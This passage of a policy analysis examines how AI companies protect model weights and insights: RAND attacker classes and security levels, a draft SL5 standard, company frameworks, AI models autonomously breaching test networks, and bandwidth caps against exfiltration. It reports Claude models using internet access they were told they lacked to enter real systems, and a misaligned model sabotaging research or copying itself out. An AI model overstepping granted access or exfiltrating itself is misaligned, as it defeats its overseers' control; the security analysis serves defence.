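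Some of the measures would also help against unlisted attacks. From SL3 upwards, RAND tells developers to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. It says they should keep the weights in fewer places, minimise the software around them and, at SL4, stop trusting ordinary hardware at critical points. A thief with a new method would then have less to attack. But nobody can score these measures against a vector that isn't on the list, so how far they make up for the list's gaps is a matter of judgement.

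The cut-off between 1 and 2 also favours attackers. A score of 1 covers any chance of success from zero to 20 per cent, and RAND's rule counts that whole range as infeasible. If a crime syndicate has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding with an attack vector, SL3 may include no defences against that vector.

The scores are also weak evidence of whether the finished levels work. Experts scored each vector against an average technology company with roughly SL1 security, and counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights. The scores help in deciding which vectors to worry about, but the claim that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 still rests on the experts' general view of the whole package.

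### Where the experts disagreed

The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attacker classes. They disagreed much more about physical entry, suppliers, human intelligence and the two strongest classes, and especially about side channels and whether attackers have large stocks of unknown software flaws. For attacks specific to AI, they mostly agreed that the answers were unknown.

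The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought SL3's measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. A compromise between these views may be a practical place to start, but the fact that it is a compromise isn't evidence that it is correct. SL5 as RAND describes it would mostly waste money if the first view is right, and would give a false sense of security if the second is.

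Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They also argued about capping the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

More interviews might not settle these questions, because the people who know most about what states can do often can't publish what they know, and company engineers can't check what they're told. The NRC has a similar problem with its secret design basis threat, but its staff can read the intelligence before they set the limit.

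### One scale for every attacker

RAND defines its classes as cumulative, so OC4 attackers can do everything that OC3 attackers can. RAND acknowledges that real attackers differ in money, skill, numbers, infrastructure and access, and that it combined these into one scale for simplicity.

Terrorists fit this scale badly. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3 and says that each score represents the class member who is best at that attack, yet OC3 scores only 1 for an armed break-in. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, assume that terrorists will come armed. RAND's score is still defensible, because gunmen who seize a data centre may not know how to find the weights or get them out, whereas gunmen at a reactor only need to destroy something. But a company that wanted to protect its data centre from sabotage as well as theft couldn't rely on its security level alone.

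A company's own government is also hard to classify. RAND mostly assumes that the attacking state is foreign and wants to stay hidden. It says that companies will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. Such a service might have only modest technical skills and still be able to enter a company's premises with a warrant.

The design basis threat avoids some of these problems because officials fill in each attribute separately and can describe several types of adversary. But two such descriptions are hard to compare. With a single scale, a legislator can ask a company whether it has reached SL3 and understand roughly what the answer means. RAND tells readers to adjust the levels if their attackers don't fit. For ordinary hacking, where money, skill and infrastructure tend to go together, the simplification probably does little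 harm.

### Insiders

Putting insiders in OC3 is harder to justify. A disgruntled researcher and a crime syndicate have very different abilities. RAND groups them because robust protection against either takes a similar level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets. But the scale is supposed to rank attackers by what they can do, and this grouping places insiders by what the defender has to spend.

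SL2 therefore leaves out insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could truthfully claim to have reached SL2 while any of its engineers could steal the weights.

Insiders also vary widely in the damage they could do. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team, but the person who runs the security system could do more damage with no budget. Outsiders in any class may also have inside help, which the IAEA's model form for a design basis threat treats as an attribute that any adversary might have. If AI companies did the same, they would ask what each class could do with inside help, and an OC2 attacker with it might be more dangerous than an OC3 attacker without it.

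### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top level, SL5, into requirements engineers could build to. The first draft was published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

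The draft adopts OC5 as its adversary. Developers would train and run their most important models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside one building, where only approved and digitally signed code could run. A physical cap on outgoing data would limit theft if everything else failed. Rooms would meet an adapted version of US standards for handling secret intelligence, with no windows or wireless devices. Staff would fall into five tiers by what they can access, and only the top tier could enter unescorted, always in pairs. Ranking staff by access deals with insiders more directly than placing them on the attacker scale.

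Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, where RAND had written "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. Their draft gives little reason for the stronger wording, and its open questions cast doubt on it. Its contributors don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites would withstand attack by a state. They also say that no available method reliably detects malicious material hidden in training data by a sophisticated adversary.

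The draft also relies on AI chips to keep weights secret even when an attacker controls the computer around them. But commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, while an OC5 operation might well include them. An SL5 plan that used today's chips would therefore depend on parts designed for a weaker attacker. New security features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues want developers to press chip makers for them now.

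The standard also counts a misaligned AI model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers, as a kind of insider. Many defences against states would also hinder such a model, but this version contains none designed specifically for it.

### Protecting ideas instead of files

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies RAND's five classes to a different target, algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Stealing weights gives an attacker one working model, but an attacker with the computers, data and engineers to use a stolen insight may be able to improve every model they train.

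Some of the most valuable insights fit into a few sentences, whereas weights take up terabytes of storage. Workshop participants said even the central idea behind the transformer, the design that most modern language models use, could have leaked through a conversation at a party. The researchers therefore list 44 attack vectors, including six that are specific to insights, such as drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. They warn that this list isn't exhaustive either.

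The attackers are the same as before, but some are much more dangerous to this target. The 20 experts who took part judged several vectors feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. These vectors work mainly because the defender makes a mistake, so the attacker's budget hardly matters. One can therefore infer little about the danger from an attacker's class without also knowing what the attacker wants to steal.

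The five insight security levels (ISL) rely mainly on dividing knowledge among groups of staff so that few people know everything. At ISL2, staff informally limit what they share to the teams that need to know. By ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive groups, and the measures include travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL4 and ISL5 to disrupt research more than the equivalent levels for weights. An organisation might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for insights.

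The new study also improves on the 2024 method by having experts judge how well attacks could be countered as well as how feasible they were. The researchers compared the two judgments to find levels that looked too weak or too strong. Both judgments are still expert opinion, and they again varied with the experts' backgrounds. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states.

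### What AI companies say they defend against

RAND doesn't tell companies which security level to choose, and they have chosen different ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections. An earlier version of the policy aimed ASL-3 security at theft by non-state attackers, according to the summary in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amended standard didn't require protection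 against a skilled senior researcher acting alone, whom RAND would place in OC3.

For models that could replace scarce experts in creating new weapons of this kind, or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4. For models that automate research, it also recommends that developers restrict even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. But it says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that stopped while others continued might leave the world less safe. Its own plans for when AI automates research include ambitious security projects and logging all critical development work.

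SL4 may be too low for that stage. Anthropic wants protection from thieves backed by top-tier states, but RAND designed SL4 to defend against those states' standard operations and SL5 to defend against their top-priority ones. Thiergart and colleagues name a laboratory close to fully automated AI research as a primary use for SL5. The most capable states would probably make more than a standard effort to steal a model that could do the work of a whole research staff. Anthropic says the requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers, though, so it could still raise it.

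Anthropic would also let developers leave out attackers who are themselves bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. This makes sense if the main worry is that a thief would use the model recklessly. But it excludes a capable attacker on the grounds of good behaviour, and the IAEA urges caution about excluding capable groups for an apparent lack of motive. A company that stops defending against a rival would need time to rebuild those defences if the rival left the regime.

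Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm, according to the summary in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. These are almost exactly the OC3 attackers for whom RAND designed SL3, so the label leaves it unclear how much of SL3 Google intends to adopt. The level does not cover operations by states.

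Google can also accept a model's security on other grounds, for example if it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. One argument for this is that a thief who finds one company's weights well protected can steal similar ones elsewhere. But the rule defines adequate security by other companies' defences rather than by any attacker, so if every company followed it, they could all pass with equally poor security.

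Companies can also adopt RAND's names without its measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier framework, apparently Google's, which promised security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels. According to a footnote, this meant RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. RAND allows companies to reach a level by other means, but a company that drops the measures would have to support the level's claim about attackers with its own evidence.

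The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the kinds of security controls that a highly capable model needs, such as layered defences and limited access, without tying them to one of RAND's attacker classes. An auditor can more easily check whether such controls exist than whether they would stop a crime syndicate, but outsiders can't tell from the controls which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

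No AI company faces anything like the NRC's mock attacks. RAND's figures suggest that a company could imitate an outside OC3 operation fairly well by hiring ten experienced professionals for several months and giving them $1 million. It could also pay 100 people for a year, but it couldn't lawfully give them a state's power to intercept communications. Nobody is likely to stage a billion-dollar OC5 attack as a test, so evidence for SL5 will have to come from tests of its parts and from argument.

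Even the tests that companies could afford lack agreed rules. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Ways to audit the security of AI companies ranked seventh for importance, and specifications for red teams matched to particular adversaries ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Several of its authors disclose that they work for a company that sells such services. The rules are still missing, though, and until they exist, a company that announces a security level is relying largely on its own assessment.

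The scores behind the levels can also become outdated, because they reflect RAND's estimates of what each class could do at the time. RAND noted that seven vectors, including social engineering and all five attacks specific to AI, could change very quickly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. A group with ten people and $1 million would then still fit the description of OC3, but SL3 might no longer stop it.

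## What happens to attacker classes when AI adds skill

RAND can rank attackers by people, time and money because skill has usually cost money. Breaking into a well-defended network took experienced hackers, who had to be paid. If OC3's budget of $100,000 per professional covers about a hundred working days, an OC1 amateur's $1,000 would hire one such professional for a day. A defender who knew an attacker's approximate budget could therefore roughly estimate what the attacker could do.

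An AI model that does a professional's work weakens this link, because an amateur can rent it by the hour. The effect on the classes depends on how one defines them. If OC1 means everyone with up to $1,000, its members stay in the class but become more capable, so a defence that used to stop them may fail. That casts doubt on the second of the three conditions, that the defence holds against everything within the bound. If OC1 instead means everyone with an amateur's abilities, the defence still stops that class, but some of its former members now belong in a higher one. A company that planned only for amateurs then has to recheck the first condition, that the bound covers the real adversary. RAND's definitions include both expertise and money, so an amateur with an expert model doesn't properly fit any of them.

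### A hardened network for $168

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency. The hardest of these, Zero Energy, imitates a company network that has gone through threat modelling and a security design review, and it has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results.

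OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 runs and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)). Succeeding on all 12 runs is strong evidence about this one network, because a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent there would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so.

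Nobody planted a route, so the models must have found weaknesses that the threat modelling and the review had missed or left in place. As often happens with lists of attacks, the attacker, in this case software, went beyond what the people who checked Zero Energy had listed.

Three conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

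The safeguards matter most against criminals with ordinary accounts. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they don't hinder a thief who already has the weights and could use the stolen model to help steal the next one, and they wouldn't hinder anyone using a published model that was as capable. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* puts China's AI seven to eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026. If that gap holds, and a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of such a model, attackers could have these abilities without safeguards around the middle of 2027.

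The lack of defenders is harder to weigh. A security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it, though a five-hour attack could be over before the morning shift arrives. RAND assumes that outsiders up to OC3 start with no access, so the models' extra access gave them an advantage that a real outsider would have to obtain. Companies make setup errors too, but an attack that included getting in from outside might cost well over $168.

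### The price beside an OC3 budget

The top OC3 budget of $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at $168 each, and even OC1's $1,000 would pay for five. Budget is therefore a very poor predictor of whether a network like Zero Energy would withstand an attacker who has some initial access and the model without its safeguards.

RAND's figure is an upper limit for a whole operation, including choosing a target, getting in, staying hidden and paying ten people. AISI's $168 is the cost of running a model in a laboratory, so it doesn't show that an OC3 operation now costs that amount. Measuring the saving would require paying a human team to attack the same network under the same conditions. A store of model weights at SL3 would also have specific protections against weight theft, such as interfaces that make the weights harder to copy.

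Results on real systems are less one-sided. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38 per cent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). On this evidence, an attacker with Astra is much more capable than one with Sol but would still fail against many targets.

### More flaws, and the same share exploited

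The price of finding a flaw has also fallen quickly. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes giving seven generally available models the same task, to find one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The flaw was out of reach in May 2026. In July a model found it for $43, and by September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. This is a single flaw, and Xint sells AI security testing. The testers also knew there was a flaw to find, whereas an attacker may pay for many searches that find nothing. Even so, a tenfold fall in price over two months lets an attacker pay for many more failed searches.

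Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

If the percentage is accurate, the number of flaws that attackers exploit has roughly doubled, even though the share has stayed steady. At 1.4 per cent, the 2025 total gives fewer than 700 exploited flaws, while 100,000 gives 1,400. The share for 2026 could still rise, because attackers have had less time to exploit this year's flaws than last year's.

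In September the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria saw no increase in the use of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the defender has a fix. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, guesses that opportunistic attackers don't need new flaws because years-old ones still bring in enough money. His observation is compatible with the doubling, since attackers can exploit more flaws after publication without finding any themselves. But it is one practitioner's impression, and it leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed.

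If Sanabria is right, many attackers could already do more than they bother to do. That helps a small business, which only needs to be slightly harder to attack than other businesses. It helps an AI company much less, because someone who wants a particular model's weights can't settle for an easier victim with old software. Attacker classes are supposed to describe what attackers could do, and a year with few opportunistic attacks is poor evidence about that.

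### Estimates of uplift by class

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how much AI helps each class of attacker. Its nine models cover criminal and state attacks, from phishing by OC1 amateurs to espionage by OC5 states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The models measure harm as economic loss, and none concerns AI model weights.

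For ransomware attacks by OC3 groups on small and medium-sized firms, the estimate without AI is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

The 6.4 per cent is the product of the attackers' chances of success at each step, because one failure ends the attempt. They have an estimated 65 per cent chance of spreading through the firm's network, for example, and an 80 per cent chance of completing the final encryption. Small improvements therefore compound, so if AI raised the chance of success at each of five steps by a tenth, the overall chance would rise by 61 per cent.

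To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for this ransomware case. A language model playing five different experts answered for all nine cases. Its answers for ransomware were as follows, with 5th to 95th percentile ranges in brackets.

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
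|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Annual loss | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The two central estimates with AI are the peaks of lopsided distributions, whose averages are higher, so AI may still have added something even though $102 million and $103 million are nearly equal. The ranges are more informative. With the AI of October 2025, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. The human experts expected larger increases than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

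The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine cases, most of all in OC1 phishing, and lowered it for OC5 espionage and for OC3 ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues suspect that these two falls come partly from how the language model gave its ranges. They found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and they left out any response by defenders. No experiment links a benchmark score to a criminal's success rate, so getting from one to the other relies on opinion. The AI in the middle column is also more than a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra. The estimates span a 200-fold range, which is too wide to justify moving a boundary between classes. They are more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two people who expect very different losses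 can check whether they disagree about the number of groups, the number of attempts or the chance of success.

### Twenty tries at 5 per cent

RAND's scores are for a single operation, but an attacker may try again, as with the ten operations against an SL4 system. If an attack vector has a 5 per cent chance of success on each of 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Under RAND's rule for filling the security levels, that vector would still count as infeasible. So would the ransomware groups' attacks, which have a 6.4 per cent chance of success, even though each group succeeds about 13 times a year at 200 attempts a year.

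These groups can spread their attempts over hundreds of firms. A weight thief has only a few possible targets and must keep trying them, so the tries may not be independent. Suppose that half of all companies have a weakness that gives the thief a 10 per cent chance on each try, and the other half cannot be breached. The average chance is still 5 per cent, but 20 tries against one company succeed with probability 44 per cent, instead of the 64 per cent expected if the tries were independent.

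An alert defender reduces the figure much further. If each failed attempt has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the thief, and the company then shuts the thief out for good, the original 64 per cent falls to 21. The absence of defenders in AISI's test therefore matters a great deal, and a company that can't detect failed attempts should worry about even a low probability of success.

AI makes repetition cheaper. With $10,000, the top of OC2's budget, an attacker could pay for 59 runs at $168 each. Even if each run independently had only a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 45 per cent. Cryptographers allow for this by including the number of queries, q, in their definition of an attacker. RAND's classes include no such number, which mattered less when budgets kept the number of attempts low.

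### What an attack costs a state

Budgets are a poor guide to states for a different reason: states can reuse tools they have already paid for, such as the $500,000 browser attack in RAND's example. A state that already has the tool needs to cover only the marginal cost of using it again, which can't be inferred from the tool's price. It might therefore steal a company's second-best model even if that model wasn't worth $500,000 to it.

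The extra use still costs the state something, because the victim might discover the method and report it, and a software update would then make it useless. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, each use costs the state an expected $50,000. States therefore have a reason to save their best methods for important targets, which gives ordinary companies some protection.

AI could erode that protection even though the leading states already have expert hackers. If a model helped a state replace the lost method for $50,000, the expected loss from each use would fall to $5,000, and the state could afford to use its tools on many more targets. AI would then increase the number of OC4 operations more than the skill used in each one.

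AI also gives ordinary attackers something like a state's cost advantage. GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 is a marginal cost too, because it covers only running the model. OpenAI has already paid for the research and computers that went into making it.

### Defenders with the same models

A company can use the same model to attack its own network. Imitating an outside OC3 attack used to mean hiring about ten professionals for months. At AISI's prices, a company could rehearse an attack after every major change and fix whatever the model found. Many of the flaws behind the 2026 figures are on record because somebody reported them, so owners can repair them. AI companies have an unusual advantage because they can test their defences with a new model before anyone outside has it.

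A clean test doesn't stay reassuring for long, though. Zero Energy withstood every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, so an owner who tested with the older model would have concluded that the network was sound. GPT-6 Astra then broke in on every completed run, although the network was no weaker.

Defenders may also be slower to act on what they learn. Rosen and Covino think that developers give defenders an advantage by letting them use a new model first, but only if information reaches them fast enough to fix flaws in time. Without sustained government support, they expect defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers. Murray and colleagues made a similar assumption when they left defenders out of their models. The assumption is plausible for a hospital, which has to check that a repair won't disable its equipment, while an attacker can try things and see what breaks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’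 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's cyber agency told organisations to reassess their resilience after AISI's test.

### Reassigning attackers

RAND's classes could remain useful if defenders treated them as descriptions of ability and reassigned attackers as they improved. OpenAI already defines its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk by ability. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The definition mentions no budget, so falling prices can't make it obsolete. AISI considers its results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models.

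To turn a threshold for a model into a judgement about people, someone still has to work out who can use the model without its safeguards. This group changes when a thief steals the weights or a laboratory publishes an equivalent model.

Reassigning attackers to another class also works badly when the classes form a single scale. Three extortionists with $10,000 belong in OC2. A model like Astra might give them the hacking ability of an OC3 syndicate, but not its money for bribes. Neither class would then fit them, because OC2 would understate what they can do online and OC3 would overstate what they can do in person.

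A more precise fix is to change individual scores. Under RAND's rule, for example, measures against unknown software flaws start at SL2 because OC1 scored only 1 for finding and using them. If experts now judged that an amateur with an AI model had a better than 20 per cent chance of doing so, OC1's score would rise to 2 and those measures would move down to SL1. The score for an armed break-in could stay unchanged. RAND identified seven vectors that could change very quickly, so a reviewer could begin with those and leave most of the other 31 for later.

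Such reviews would have to be frequent. The IAEA suggests reviewing a design basis threat every 12 to 18 months. The first AI success against AISI's small, weakly defended network came only about eight months before the results on Zero Energy. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a shift from AI that assisted individual attackers to AI agents that carried out multi-stage attacks, which took less than a year, up to November 2025. Rosen and Covino cite an estimate that model performance doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in 12 months and about 23-fold in 18, though nobody knows how much an eightfold gain on tests would help an attacker against a real company.

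Abilities arrive with particular models, so it would make more sense to rescore the affected vectors whenever a model passes a test that its predecessors failed, and again when people can get a comparable model without safeguards. This would probably work better than a fixed schedule. A company can respond to a new score within weeks if the remedy is faster software updates, but not if the remedy is a different building or a new kind of chip.

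That delay is worst at the top of the scale. RAND defines OC5 partly by expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, so the expertise needed to qualify as OC5 rises as public models improve, even if nobody revises the definition. The protections in a finished SL5 data centre don't improve automatically. If developers complete one in 2029, it will have to withstand the OC5 attackers of 2029, but the expert scores behind RAND's levels date from 2024.

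## Limits that hold whatever route the attacker takes

A thief with a capable AI model may break into a network sooner, but still can't send data out faster than the connections allow. Bounds on effect rely on limits like this, so they don't become obsolete just because attackers gain skill. For model weights, the main example is a cap on how fast data can leave the place where a company stores them.

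### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with a trillion weights, each stored as 16 bits, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Suppose all data leaving the building passes through one link, which carries at most 1 megabit (a million bits) a second. Sending the weights out would take at least 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. At 100 megabits a second, it would take less than two days.

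Thieves can compress the file first. Rounding each weight to 4 bits usually makes a model somewhat worse, but it cuts the time to a quarter. In general, a thief who makes a file of S bits k times smaller and sends it at R bits a second needs at least

t = S / (kR) seconds.

| Outbound limit | 2 terabytes | After fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
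| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 50 kilobits a second | 10 years | 2.5 years |

A slow transfer gives the company more chances to notice it. If monitoring has a 2 per cent chance of catching the transfer on any given day, it catches the theft of compressed data 61 per cent of the time at 1 megabit a second, when the transfer takes 46 days. At 100 megabits a second, the transfer takes 11 hours and monitoring catches it only about 1 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the chance of detection each day is independent of the other days. If the thief has disabled the monitoring, a slower transfer does not make detection more likely.

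### What the limit depends on

The weights have to cross the link whether the thief used a stolen password, a bribed engineer or a software flaw that nobody else knows about, and at most Rt bits can cross the link in t seconds. The limit therefore covers even network attacks that nobody has thought of.

The limit has to be in hardware, because an intruder who controls the network can often change a software setting. If the transmitter can't physically send more than 1 megabit a second, somebody has to go into the building and replace it to raise the limit.

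The company also has to count every exit, including backup lines, maintenance ports and other buildings that hold the same weights. A thief with access to ten such buildings could take a different tenth of the file from each. If each building had a link of 1 megabit a second, the thief would have the whole file in about 19 days instead of 185.

Defenders therefore still need a list, but it is a list of exits. It's easier to complete than a list of attacks, since an inspector can walk round the building and trace the cables, but people still miss exits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in another organisation's computing environment, where a configuration mistake had left internet access open. Claude models that had been told they had no such access used it to get into real computer systems. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified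 government networks, which are supposed to have no link to the internet, found unintended communication about 300 times a year.

The extra time is useful only if somebody notices the theft before it finishes. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's models and had access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. They never had access to the weights, but the case gives some idea of how long an intrusion can last. In two weeks, a thief limited to 1 megabit a second could copy about 30 per cent of the compressed weights file, while one limited to 100 megabits a second would finish on the first day.

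State attackers may stay hidden for much longer. RAND cites a study of 17 sets of malware that used USB devices to get into isolated networks. All were probably the work of states, and many operated for years before anyone detected them.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, one of more than 100 new security controls. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits preliminary and more experimental than the other controls. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still find it very difficult to remove the model weights before being detected. Because of the limits, staff had already had to work out where data was leaving the company's systems, which helped them detect intruders.

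This plan relies on detection. When monitoring shows unusual bandwidth use, Anthropic can block the traffic. In February 2026 Anthropic described the limits as "network-level restrictions" that make removing several terabytes slower and easier to detect. This modest claim is reasonable because an intruder with enough control of the network might be able to change the limits.

Later in 2026 the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so staff must permit each exception. This should make the count of exits more reliable, because any connection that staff overlook stays blocked. Outsiders can't tell how many exceptions there are. ai.rud.is reports that the August risk report still lists bandwidth limits among ten main controls, but that Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version without saying which six.

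The next step would be an air gap, which leaves the network with no connection to any outside network. The rate R is then zero in theory. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main work processes under air-gapped conditions, mostly to find out how much the isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on physical security to match, which an air gap needs because people can still carry data out.

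### A cap that works without an alarm

The draft SL5 standard goes further than Anthropic's controls. Thiergart and colleagues intend its hardware cap on data leaving the weight enclaves to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt. Staff would set the cap based on the model's size and the expected attacker.

A bandwidth limit works only if the transfer takes longer than the attacker can wait. At 1 megabit a second, stealing the compressed model takes 46 days, which is far too short because an OC5 operation can last for years. At 50 kilobits a second, slightly slower than an old dial-up modem, it takes two and a half years. If Chinese laboratories stay less than a year behind the American frontier, one of them might have built something better by then. But a thief who wants help with a biological weapon has less reason to care whether the model is out of date.

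A link of 50 kilobits a second can carry about 1,000 words of plain text a second. That may be enough for a research group, but not for a public chatbot. If 100 million people each receive 5,000 words a day, the company sends out about 3 terabytes of text a day. This requires a link of about 280 megabits a second, which could carry out the 2 terabytes of weights in 16 hours.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and they say developers need other controls where this isn't true. Developers can also reduce the output, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out.

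These figures may partly explain what RAND calls a "heated debate" among its experts. Some thought that limiting the output of systems with access to the weights was extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it wouldn't work and would do severe harm. RAND doesn't report their reasons in detail, but both groups could be right about the harm if one was thinking of a research enclave and the other of a commercial service. The sceptics have a strong case that the limit wouldn't work if it is as high as 100 megabits a second, but a much weaker one at 50 kilobits a second, unless the thief can avoid the link.

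### Ways round the limit

An attacker can avoid the cap in several ways. A courier who takes an hour to carry out a 2-terabyte drive moves data at 4.4 gigabits per second. The draft standard itself relies on couriers, because it requires any transfer above the cap to travel on encrypted drives. Someone who steals a drive still needs the key, but a 256-bit key can cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in less than a thousandth of a second. RAND points out that side channels, which are usually too slow for whole models, can also leak keys.

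Other valuable secrets, such as a model's architecture, are small enough for an engineer to remember. A thief who controls the computers in an enclave may not need to remove anything, and could instead sabotage the model or query it there. A bandwidth limit prevents none of this, although it restricts how much of the model's answers the thief can take away.

A thief can also copy what a model does without copying its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. This is called distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtains at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and uses them to make a model measurably better at risky tasks such as hacking. If each transcript is 100 kilobytes, or about 17,000 words, sending 10,000 of them over a 1-megabit-per-second link takes about two and a quarter hours. The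 resulting model may be much worse than the original, but no cap can stop this kind of theft without also stopping ordinary use of the model.

The only remedy is to make the permitted output less useful for training. Anthropic summarises its models' reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text the models produce between actions. In its tests, this clearly reduced what imitators gained in coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. The company described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

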